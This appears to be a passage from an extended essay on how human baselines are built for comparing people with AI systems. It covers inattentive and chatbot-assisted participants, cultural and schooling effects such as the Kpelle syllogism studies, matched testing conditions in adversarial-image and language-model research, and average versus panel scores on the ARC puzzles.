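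Other items are debatable. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference, and most of them disagreed with the key on three. For example, in the key, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 who answered said it did not. Six items are too few to show how common the problem is, but these people presumably cared about language and still scored badly by the key.

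Paying the same people more would help separate the two explanations. If the low score came from carelessness, the score should rise with higher pay. If people still gave the same "wrong" answers and could defend them, the researchers should check the answer key. A faulty key can also distort a drop in accuracy if the altered questions contain more errors than the originals.

### Answers that come from a chatbot

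Paying for accuracy can also encourage participants to ask a chatbot, since that may be the easiest way to get a right answer. If they do, the human score partly reflects the chatbot's performance. The lapse formula still applies if *l* becomes the share of answers copied from a chatbot and *g* becomes the chatbot's accuracy.

Suppose people working without help score 80% on the original task and 78% on the altered one, while a chatbot scores 95% and 65%. If people copy 30% of their answers from the chatbot, their scores will be 84.5% and 74.1%. The drop grows from 2 points to more than 10, so people look more like the chatbot, and a critic has weaker evidence that they are robust. If the chatbot is instead accurate on both versions, the copied answers will raise both scores and hide mistakes that people would have made.

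Researchers cannot easily tell how often this happens, because participants who break the rules have reason to hide it. Chang and colleagues made participants confirm repeatedly that they would not use outside tools, warned them that using them could affect their pay, and stopped them from copying the question text. They also checked whether the bonus had raised accuracy by an implausible amount, and took the small rise of 3 points as a sign that it had not led to cheating.

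A further check covered the 66 cases in which people got a question wrong alone and then right with the study's chatbot. In 63 of them, the new answer matched the chatbot's. This suggests that people were relying on the chatbot they were supposed to use, but it provides little information about the answers they gave alone, which are the ones a human baseline needs.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for participants who answered too much like language models. This method works best when models make distinctive mistakes. A person using a very accurate model would be hard to distinguish from a person who is good at the task. Testing people in a supervised room would be more secure, but it would cost more and probably reach a narrower group.

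### Whether to leave inattentive people out

The argument for excluding inattentive people is that their answers are almost no evidence of what they understand. Someone who presses "walk" without reading the question about the car wash has performed badly but has not shown a lack of competence. Counting that answer as a human failure would excuse a machine that processed the question and still got it wrong.

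The argument for keeping inattentive participants in the baseline is that lapses are human failures. People get bored, misread things and hurry at work as well as in experiments. A company that compares a machine with only its most attentive employees will overestimate how well its staff usually perform. Excluding participants after seeing the scores also lets researchers choose the result, because they can keep removing the worst performers until people look as capable as the researchers expected.

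Whether researchers should exclude inattentive participants depends on the claim. For a claim about understanding, they should leave out people who were not trying. For a claim about fitness for a job, they should test workers under their usual incentives and keep the lapses that would happen in that job. A crowdworker's lapses on a five-dollar survey are poor evidence about a pharmacist's lapses at work. For a claim that machines work unlike human minds, it again makes sense to leave out random answers, because they mostly obscure the pattern of human errors.

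Lapses are only noise if people lapse equally often on both versions of a task, but if they lapse more on the altered version, the alteration may be the cause. Perhaps the new problem confused them so much that they gave up. Excluding everyone who gave up would then hide part of the effect that the researchers set out to measure, even when their claim is about understanding. This is a good reason to use attention checks that are separate from the altered problems, and to set the exclusion rules before looking at any scores.

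Critics also need to apply the same standard to machines. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of ten attempts at the car wash question, so it could evidently produce the right answer, and Wunderlich accepts that models with mixed results have the capability. Its three wrong answers may be something like lapses, although a model does not get bored. IBM's Chris Hay says the models that fail the question are usually small or have extended reasoning switched off, so testing the same model with more reasoning would be a reasonable way to check whether its errors are lapses.

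Researchers can often show that the exclusions barely matter. Studdiford and Lupyan dropped 20 of their 162 participants. If those 20 had guessed on every problem, including them would have lowered the human score from 0.71 to about 0.68, and both scores are far from perfect. Lewis and Mitchell rejected only two people in their first letter-string study, so the exclusions can hardly explain why their crowdworkers beat GPT-3.

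### What researchers should report

Readers can make this kind of check only if researchers publish the details. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that the sources of SuperGLUE's human scores often omitted such details. Some left out the number of participants or how researchers recruited them, and others left out how much participants' scores varied.

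Cowley and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to check that people understand the task and that the pay is fair. They want researchers to include attention checks and easy questions with clear answers, and to recruit crowdworkers with good records. They also advise asking participants how hard they found the task. The report should give a measure of how much participants differed, such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval, and information about their experience with the task. Members of the research team should not serve as participants, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. Shankar and colleagues' five labellers would not meet that condition, because they all co-wrote the paper.

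In the framework's demonstration, people on Mechanical Turk learned to recognise computer-generated objects, sometimes from a single example. About 10% of the trials were attention checks or easy questions with clear answers. The researchers set the pay at roughly $15 an hour, based on how fast people worked in a pilot, and collected 50 responses to each trial. Participants' ratings of mental effort suggested that the task was demanding but not exhausting. The article reports that 134 people remained after the quality checks, but not how many were removed, so readers can't judge the checks' effect.

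*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out similar requirements for AI developers. At a minimum, they have to state how much time people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, they also have to say how they motivated people, how long a typical question took, and whether there were any signs of poor motivation or failure to follow instructions. The standard gives an invented example in which 15 experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and 14 of them rate their own effort as at least 8 out of 10.

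The standard describes a risk that unmotivated experts would set the human baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Yet a developer can meet its minimum requirements without saying anything about the experts' motivation. For a test of dangerous knowledge, that omission could matter more than a small difference in the experts' qualifications.

Neither document requires enough to support a claim about brittleness. Researchers should put the same number of attention checks among the original and the altered problems, and report the failure rate for each set. They should also publish the drop in human scores between the two sets, with and without the participants they excluded. If the machine's drop is larger than both figures, critics can call the machine more brittle than those people without first settling who was paying attention.

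## Culture and schooling

Most of the human scores above come from students, crowdworkers and researchers. The studies that report where these people lived usually name a rich English-speaking country. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected to relying on such samples and coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They argue that behavioural scientists routinely make claims about human psychology in general after testing only people from WEIRD societies, which assumes either that people differ little between societies or that the usual participants are typical of the species. Their review of research on different populations found that results often vary a good deal, with WEIRD people frequently at one extreme.

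The objection matters for judgments of brittleness because critics who say that people would not fail usually mean people in general. A change that barely affects undergraduates in Seattle may affect adults who never went to school, or the other way round.

### A disputed example from vision

The best-known example in support of the WEIRD critique is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards, with fins extending past the ends of the line. The second line looks longer. Anyone who falls for the illusion gives a different answer because of an irrelevant feature, much as a brittle machine does.

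Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, recount how the Müller-Lyer illusion became an example of cultural difference. In the 1960s, Segall and colleagues showed it to people in more than a dozen societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, people in many other societies saw a weak one, and San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed not to see it at all. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among rectangular, carpentered buildings learn to read the fins as the corners of walls, and that other people don't. Henrich and colleagues called the illusion a "culturally evolved byproduct".

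Amir and Firestone think this account is almost certainly wrong. Other animals experience the illusion, and so do people who were born blind and later gained their sight. It also occurs in senses other than vision, and with figures that have no straight lines. These findings count against the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, but it could still be stronger in some societies than in others. Amir and Firestone reexamined the older fieldwork on such differences and found it inconsistent. In 1905, for example, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, experienced the illusion more strongly than the English did.

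Researchers have since compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and report large differences in how these groups see a range of illusions. Because the dispute continues, the Müller-Lyer illusion is a shaky example, but the WEIRD critique does not depend on it alone.

### Syllogisms in Kpelle villages

Research on reasoning is more relevant to the dispute about AI brittleness. Solving a syllogism means working out what follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave syllogisms to people in Central Asia, many of whom had little or no schooling, and found that they often answered from experience rather than from the premises. American psychologists later did similar research among the Kpelle people of Liberia.

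Cole and Scribner report in *Culture and Thought* (1974) that Kpelle villagers answered only 33% of such problems correctly, and usually gave a wrong reason even when they were right. Young Kpelle adults who attended high school got 90% right. Schooling is the obvious explanation, though the students may have differed from the villagers in other ways too. Among children aged 10 to 14, those who had never attended school answered like the villagers, while those who had reached third grade answered more like the high-school students.

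Scribner also asked people to repeat each problem after answering it. In one problem, a chief's brother gave him either a goat or a chicken, and did not give him a goat. When the experimenter asked, "Did he give him a chicken?", one person replied, "Yes. I know he gave it to him." The answer is right, but the reason does not come from the premises. When the same person tried to repeat the problem, they left out the statement that the brother did not give a goat, even right after a second reading. The answer cannot be worked out without that statement, yet a researcher who recorded only yes or no would have counted this as successful reasoning.

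Cole and Scribner found a "refusal to remain within the boundaries of the problem" among the villagers, who changed the premises, rejected them or added facts of their own. They do not conclude that the villagers were illogical. They found no answers that broke the law of contradiction, and the main sources of error were the same kinds that affect American college students.

One of Scribner's syllogisms, quoted in *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998), shows why this need not be a failure of logic. The premises are that everyone who owns a house pays house tax and that Boima does not pay house tax, and the question is whether Boima owns a house. The expected answer is no. But someone who has seen Boima's house might say yes because they do not believe that every owner pays. That is not a logical error, since a person can reason validly without accepting the premises they are given.

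### Whether people declined the premises or lost them

Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from problems that the villagers made up. In *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research*, Scribner (1976) describes telling villagers to answer using only the information in each problem, and working through practice examples with them. After the test, she asked them for a problem of the same kind. In one tailor's problem, you see your son climb a palm tree to cut nuts, you go away to cook, and then you hear a sound. The tailor asked how you can find out whether a nut fell or your son did.

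The tailor understood that the game involved reasoning. But this problem, like Kpelle riddles, has several good answers, and whoever argues most persuasively wins a riddle contest. Scribner suggests that villagers may have treated syllogisms as riddles too. If so, they would have cared more about giving a clever reason than about whether to say yes or no.

She also reports an experiment in which Joseph Glick asked Kpelle rice farmers to group objects that belonged together. Most grouped them by use or appearance, and other researchers had taken such groupings as a sign of poor conceptual thinking. Many farmers told Glick that theirs was the clever way to do it. He then asked one to sort the objects as a stupid person would, and the farmer grouped them perfectly by category. This farmer clearly had the ability that had seemed to be missing in the first test.

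A folk-tale problem by John Gay shows how scoring can create a difference between groups. Two suitors threaten to kill a man unless he marries his daughter to one of them and accepts that suitor's gifts. One says he must take money and sickness, the other money or sickness. Gay varied the gifts and the connecting words, and gave the problems to three groups of Kpelle people and 36 American college students. All the groups gave the same percentage of wrong answers, but the Americans gave more right ones. A fifth of the Kpelle answers were irrelevant, such as that the man would rather die, and nearly all of these came when both choices were bad.

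Suppose that 20% of answers were wrong in every group and that the Americans gave no irrelevant ones. The Americans would then score 80% and the Kpelle 60%. Leaving out the irrelevant answers would raise the Kpelle score to 75%, and most of the gap would disappear. One of the Kpelle groups was made up of high-school students, who gave as many irrelevant answers as the others. Schooling therefore does not seem to explain this difference, although it probably explains much of the difference on syllogisms.

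Scribner's reading fits the person in the goat problem less well. Someone who rejects a premise should still be able to repeat it, but this person could not, even a moment after hearing it. Cole and Scribner treat such answers as essentially arbitrary, a way of getting through the task. Some villagers probably rejected the premises while others failed to keep them in mind, and the 33% figure does not separate the two groups.

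### Models whose logic depends on content

Critics may test a language model with two syllogisms of the same form, one with a believable conclusion and one with an unbelievable one. If the model gets only the believable one right, they can call it brittle, because the subject matter does not affect whether a conclusion follows. The Kpelle results show that the human baseline depends heavily on schooling. A model that got 60% of syllogisms right would do far better than the villagers and far worse than the students.

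The villagers' low score would not excuse the model, however. Their answers are poor evidence about what people can infer, because many of them seem to have been doing a different task. Scribner points out that anthropologists have recorded skilled reasoning in how people in such societies settle everyday disputes. This explanation applies less well to a language model, because its training text usually contains many school exercises from which it could learn what a syllogism is for.

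Researchers can ask a model to repeat the premises and then say what would follow if they were true. This checks whether the model has misunderstood the task, much as Scribner checked people. If the model repeats the premises correctly and still bases its answer on the content rather than the logic, it probably neither lost a premise nor misunderstood the task. If its errors disappear, it was probably treating the original question as one about facts.

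The scores of 33% and 90% are also accuracy levels, so they do not show how much a change of content affects either group. Scribner proposed a test that might show this. She expected that villagers could do better with unfamiliar subject matter because it would remind them less of riddles. People who study language models usually expect unfamiliar material to lower the models' accuracy. If she was right, the same change could lower one group's accuracy and raise another's.

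### Which people language models resemble

The WEIRD critique has also led researchers to ask which people the models most resemble. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them, on 262 variables, with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

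For each nation, the researchers calculated how closely GPT's answers matched the average human answers. The match was weaker for nations more culturally distant from the United States (r = −0.70), using a measure of distance by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) that was available for 49 of the nations. It was stronger for richer countries (r = 0.85 with income per person, on a logarithmic scale). GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. On some dimensions, though, its answers were unlike those of any nation, so it would be wrong to treat it as a typical American.

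The paper's abstract presents the correlation of −0.70 as a result about cognitive tasks, but it comes from the values survey. The evidence about thinking style comes mainly from a separate task, in which people choose the two most closely related of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD people tend to pair things of the same kind, like hair and beard, rather than things used together, like hair and shampoo. Of the 31 human populations compared with GPT, those in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland made the most similar choices. All but one of the populations took the test on a website, so the comparison leaves out most people without internet access.

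These results concern resemblance in values and thinking style, not robustness. Neither pairing is wrong, and Atari and colleagues did not measure how an irrelevant change affects accuracy. Their findings matter more for the claim that a machine works unlike a human mind. A model that pairs hair with beard may seem ordinary to a Dutch researcher and odd to someone from a society where most people choose shampoo. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, also studied values. It extended the survey comparison to five models, including Llama-3 and Qwen, and examined whether their answers conflicted with human rights principles.

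### Spatial problems in eight languages

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on reasoning about descriptions of 100 computer-generated homes, written in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German. The easiest questions ask for a fact stated in the text. Viewpoint questions require the reader to convert between fixed directions and directions relative to a person in the room, or to work out what changes when that person turns. Other questions ask where things are after a series of events.

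The researchers tested thirteen language models, none of them trained for long reasoning. The models did badly on viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 89% of the easiest questions right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint ones. The researchers claim that, in every language, every model that could handle the easy questions scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions, but their tables contain exceptions. In Korean, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4% on the easy questions and 29.4% on the viewpoint ones.

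Pan and colleagues then tested at least three native speakers of each language. The speakers had no time limit but could not take notes or draw. They scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages. On questions about events, they averaged 41.1%, ranging from 35.4% in Thai to 45.2% in Japanese. Using speakers of a different language as the baseline would therefore have made no difference on viewpoint questions and little on event questions. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from having to hold a scene in memory from text alone, and is not specific to language models or to any one language.

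That conclusion is too strong for such a small pilot. Three people cannot represent the speakers of a language, and all the participants had been to university, so the pilot varied language but hardly varied schooling. The researchers also chose harder questions for the participants and left out the easiest ones. We therefore know that people did badly on viewpoint questions, but not how much worse they did than they would have on easier questions.

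The score of exactly zero is suspicious too. Some of the viewpoint questions had yes-or-no answers, and the paper does not list them among the questions people skipped. If 24 people had each answered one such question by tossing a coin, the chance of all of them being wrong would be about 1 in 17 million. On the same kind of question, the smallest model scored 100% in Arabic and Thai and less than 2% in each of the other languages. The strict scoring or the questions themselves may therefore explain part of the human failure.

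The results for event questions suggest a difference between people and models that their shared failure hides. GPT-4o scored 52.4% in English and 29.8% in Arabic, a drop of 22.6 points. English speakers scored 42.3% and Arabic speakers 37.6%, a difference of 4.7 points. As with Tang's Chinese translation, changing the language should not matter, so GPT-4o looks brittle here. But each person answered in a native language, while one model answered in all eight languages. People fluent in both English and Arabic would make a fairer baseline, but the researchers did not test any as a separate group.

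The studies described so far that measured how much human performance drops do not report any large samples from outside WEIRD societies. We therefore do not know whether the steadiness of the Washington students or the ImageNet labellers is common among people with very different schooling.

Translating an existing test would not be enough to find out. Scribner describes how Cole varied the presentation of a task within one culture until groups that had started far apart performed equally well. Kpelle villagers remembered little of a list of words when an experimenter read it out. They did much better when the researchers linked the objects to chairs, put the words into a story or asked for one category at a time. Researchers could similarly vary the presentation of Studdiford and Lupyan's problems about soup and stoves, by reading both versions aloud and asking people to repeat them before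 answering. If a group's drop disappeared under one of these presentations, the original way of asking would be the likely cause, and researchers could try the same presentation on a machine.

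## Practice, time and answer format

The same people can also produce a different baseline if researchers test them differently. They may do better after practice and worse if they see a picture for only a fraction of a second, and they may pick an answer from a list that they would never have given in their own words. These details also affect machines' results, so researchers try to test both under matched conditions, with instructions, examples, time and answer options that place comparable demands on people and machines.

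### Firestone's three rules

Firestone takes the idea from research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. Apparently they did expect unsupported objects to fall, even though the way they handled toys didn't show it.

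For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone proposes three rules:

- Limit machines like humans, for example by making a program view pictures through something like a human eye.
- Limit humans like machines, for example by making people choose from the labels that a program has to use.
- Fit the task to each, even if people and machines then get different material.

He does not expect one study to follow all three rules, but he asks anyone who draws strong conclusions from a machine's failure to either remove the unequal constraints or argue that they don't matter. Each rule comes from an experiment that changed how researchers interpreted a difference between people and machines.

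### Brief glimpses of altered pictures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether people could be fooled by altered photographs like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. They gave ten image-recognition networks a first layer that blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the human eye does. They then calculated alterations that made the networks mistake, say, a cat for a dog. People could see the alterations, but with unlimited time they generally still saw a cat.

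The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns, and answered by pressing one of two buttons. Besides the altered pictures, they saw unaltered ones and ones with the alteration added upside down, which spoils a picture about as much but hardly affects the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on those with the upside-down alteration.

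The researchers also showed people pictures for which neither available answer was correct, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the networks' answer more often than chance. The alterations therefore pushed people towards a particular mistake, as well as making the pictures harder to see.

The effect on people was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that appears to use the same data. They estimate that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on the altered pictures than on those with the alteration upside down. In Elsayed's study, the alterations fooled two networks 57% to 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to produce them. The networks were far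 more brittle than the people, even with blurred input for the networks and a time limit for the people.

The comparison also favours people in one respect, because Elsayed and colleagues calculated the alterations from the inner workings of networks, and nobody can do the same with a brain. They point out that people with unlimited time might resist all such alterations or only those designed for networks, but it is impossible to tell which from their pictures.

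### Choosing from a machine's labels

Buckner's defence of networks that label meaningless patterns as everyday objects relies on Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). In the paper's first experiment, 200 people on Mechanical Turk saw 48 such patterns, which the network AlexNet had given labels such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Each pattern appeared above two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other patterns. People were asked to guess which label a machine had given, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

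Later experiments made the task harder by having people choose between AlexNet's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", or from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that with 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the instructions did not mention a machine and asked what the picture was.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) show in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that those percentages do not reflect strong agreement. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing. By this method, about 45% of people who couldn't see the pictures would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on half or more of the pictures.

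Dujmović and colleagues then tested 200 new people on ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. Half saw AlexNet's label with three random ones. For the other half, the researchers chose three alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For an orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

| Labels to choose from | Agreement with AlexNet | Chance |
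|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first and second preferences | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| AlexNet's label and three random ones (ten patterns) | 49.8% | 25% |
| AlexNet's label and three with similar features (ten patterns) | 28.5% | 25% |

People can easily agree with the network when the alternative labels are random, because a round yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. AlexNet had 1,000 labels available, including the tempting alternatives, and was over 99% confident in its answers for the ten patterns. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. But their own choice of labels biases the test towards disagreement, since they picked the alternatives that seemed most likely to draw people away from AlexNet's answer. The experiments with all 48 labels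 partly avoid both problems. In those experiments, people agreed with AlexNet nearly five times as often as chance but still disagreed about nine times out of ten.

Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, whereas a network that has to pick a label cannot express the difference. They do not claim that people really recognised bagels. The distinction between resembling and recognising is a fair defence of some odd answers, but not all of them, because Dujmović and colleagues also produced pictures resembling television static that networks labelled confidently and people could match to the labels only at chance.

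The patterns had no unaltered originals, so none of these figures measures a drop in accuracy. The figures are evidence about whether machines see as people do, and the conclusion depends heavily on which wrong answers the researchers offered.

### Pictures chosen for one side

Firestone's rule about fitting the task to people and networks separately comes from a dispute over cropped photographs. Ullman and colleagues found that people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, such as an aeroplane from its cockpit and wheel, but abruptly failed when the patch was made slightly smaller. Networks got worse gradually as the same patches shrank. Ullman's team concluded that people, unlike networks, rely on discrete features.

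The researchers had found those patches by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) searched for patches by testing a network instead, and its accuracy then fell abruptly, as people's had. The network needed different patches than people did, which suggests that it relied on different features.

In Ullman's test, people rather than machines looked brittle, because a slight trim to a picture ruined their performance. His team had searched for the exact point at which people began to fail, so a steep human drop was almost guaranteed. A test built from known machine failures, like Tang's brainteasers, is biased toward making machines look brittle.

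Funke and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring brittleness. They trained a network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among stray lines. On new pictures of the same kind, the network was right 99.95% of the time and people 88.39%. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell to about chance. People still scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black.

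The answer formats differed, however. People saw two pictures one after the other and said which had the closed outline, while the network judged one picture at a time. Having two pictures to compare makes the task easier. In the standard model of such judgments, someone who is right with probability *p* when comparing two pictures should be right on single pictures with probability:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √2)

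Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula assumes that people do not favour either answer. It converts 88.4% to about 80% and 90.5% to about 82%. The answer format therefore changes human accuracy by eight points or more, but people still do about two points better with white lines, and the network is still much more brittle than they are.

The first network's failure does not show exactly what it had learned. The researchers had expected the task to require following a whole outline, as they believe people do. But a second network, limited to small patches of each picture, still got close to 90% right, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. The first network seems to have used a different method, because it could handle a version of the pictures that the second one couldn't.

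### Demands that hide an ability

The same problem arises with language models. Millière and Rathkopf call a test requirement an auxiliary demand if it makes performance worse but is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Such a demand can hide the ability.

Their clearest example concerns grammar. Researchers can show a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask for the number of the better one. Or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, which often gives better results. A model may therefore have learned grammar without being able to answer questions about it, much as a young child can speak correctly without knowing what a verb is.

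Practice can create a similar mismatch. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty." The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

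The human baseline in that dispute came from trained people. Another way to match conditions would be to test untrained people, who might score lower, and this would show how much of the human lead came from practice. Adding examples for the models is also risky, because examples can teach a skill as well as explain the task. If a model succeeds only after many similar examples, a critic can reasonably ask whether it had the ability beforehand.

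Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary, as they do over counting in letter-string puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf side mostly with Webb, who treats counting as auxiliary. They argue that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can do so with little effort by looking back at the alphabet. They recommend looking inside the model to see whether the part that fails is separate from the parts that produce its successes.

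Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and tested 50 models on them. The format produces a web page for people and a prompt for models, with closely matched instructions, material and answer options. On text experiments, the best models' average answers had a squared correlation of 0.59 with the human averages, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample. Because many of the questions have no right answer, these figures measure resemblance to people.

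The same wording can make different demands on people and models, as the grammar example shows. The project also had to treat the two differently in one place. Models gave nearly the same answer every time, so to compare the spread of opinion, the researchers asked each model to describe a distribution of answers, while people gave only their own. This follows Firestone's advice to fit the task to each, although describing how opinions vary takes a different skill from having an opinion.

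### Same or different

Firestone also describes a machine failure that he thinks persists under fair testing. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on simple line drawings of shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million.

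None of the three rules explains away the networks' failure. Giving the networks human limits would not help, since people did better. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The drawings did not obviously suit people, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks.

Six examples may understate how much practice people have had at comparing shapes, an objection much like Buckner's about AlphaGo. But ducklings have had very little such practice, and a million drawings is a lot of practice at one problem.

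Kim's team suspected that the networks failed because they passed information only forwards, without the feedback that human vision has. Funke and colleagues revisited the task and concluded that feedback might not be necessary. Firestone cites their work as a solution, but one that uses inefficient brute force. On his reading, people and these networks still differ mainly in how efficiently they learn the idea of sameness.

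This evidence dates from 2020 or earlier and concerns one family of networks. Many later vision models use self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. That might help a model compare two separate shapes, so the old result should not count against current models unless they fail the same test.

### When matching goes too far

A critic can object that showing people a picture for 63 milliseconds doesn't test the understanding in question. The claim that people can tell cats from dogs is about ordinary viewing, not a glimpse masked by a burst of random patterns. The critic could add that researchers can make people perform like almost any machine by handicapping them enough.

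The objection is right for claims about understanding. A glimpse is a poor test of competence, and Millière and Rathkopf's account helps to explain why. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time resist the alterations because signals travel back and sideways through the visual system. If so, looking longer is part of the ability to recognise things, and a time limit is unfair because it removes the part that made people different from the network.

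The other ways of matching conditions are easier to defend because they leave people as they were. Blurring a network's input removes detail that people could never have seen, and explaining the task to a language model removes an obstacle for the machine. Similarly, researchers gave the chimpanzee Nim signs to use rather than stopping human children from speaking. When comparing understanding, researchers should generally remove obstacles from the weaker side before adding any to the stronger one.

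Time limits make more sense when the question is whether a machine works like a human mind. Firestone suggests that networks without feedback may correspond to fast, early vision rather than slower thought. Researchers can test that idea by showing people images only briefly. If people's answers matched the network's, that would show only that the network resembles one stage of human vision.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the shared weakness depends on the time limit. People could look at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked before choosing which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. In one experiment, when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the same version as the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the pictures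 chose that version 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people was statistically reliable, so people share a little of the machines' sensitivity even without a time limit. But choosing the more catlike of two omelettes is not a mistake, and people seldom made mistakes when asked what an altered picture showed. With the larger alterations from Elsayed's study and no time limit, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the alteration was upside down. The researchers accept that some of this difference may have come from the alterations covering important parts of the picture.

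A test of whether an AI system is fit for a job should give people about as much time as they would have on the job. A driver may have only a moment to read a road sign, so a fair comparison with a self-driving car would give people about that long. A radiologist can study a scan for several minutes and should have as long in the test, even if the program answers in a second.

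## Average and panel scores on the ARC puzzles

Researchers can combine people's individual results into one human baseline by reporting an average score or a panel score. The average score is the mean success rate of individual people, and the panel score is the share of tasks that at least a set number of people in a group solved. On one version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles, the published human average is 60% and the panel score is 100%.

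The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In one, small coloured rectangles have different numbers of holes, and the solver has to colour each larger shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, and each is meant to have its own rule. ConceptARC later used the same format.

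### About ten crowdworkers per puzzle

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of people on the original ARC puzzles, with 1,729 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. The original ARC has 400 public training puzzles and 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. Most participants got five puzzles at random from one of the two sets. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately.

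| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average after two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average after three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Of the 946 people who were given evaluation puzzles, 242 left before finishing. The average score would have been 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they left undone, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. The missing answers alone therefore leave a range of 13 points, though LeGris and colleagues think both extremes are unrealistic.

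The choice of puzzles matters even more. An earlier estimate that people average 83.8% came from 40 of the training puzzles. Those 40 were apparently easier than the rest, since people averaged 76.2% on all 400. On the evaluation puzzles they averaged 64.2%. A program that scored 70% on the evaluation puzzles would therefore beat the human average on those puzzles but seem worse than people if compared with the earlier estimate.

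The average also describes few of the participants. On the evaluation puzzles, 33.8% of people solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on each of five puzzles, only about 11% would solve all five and 0.6% would solve none. People who left after one or two puzzles account for some of the difference, but participants must also have differed a lot in ability or effort.

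The best system that LeGris and colleagues list for comparison used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 candidate programs per puzzle, and scored 42.0% with two attempts. That was 18 points below the average person and 56 points below the panel, which scored 97.8% because a puzzle counted as solved if at least one person solved it in two attempts.

### How 60% and 100% can describe the same people

Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of solving a puzzle. The probability that at least two of them solve it is:

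1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

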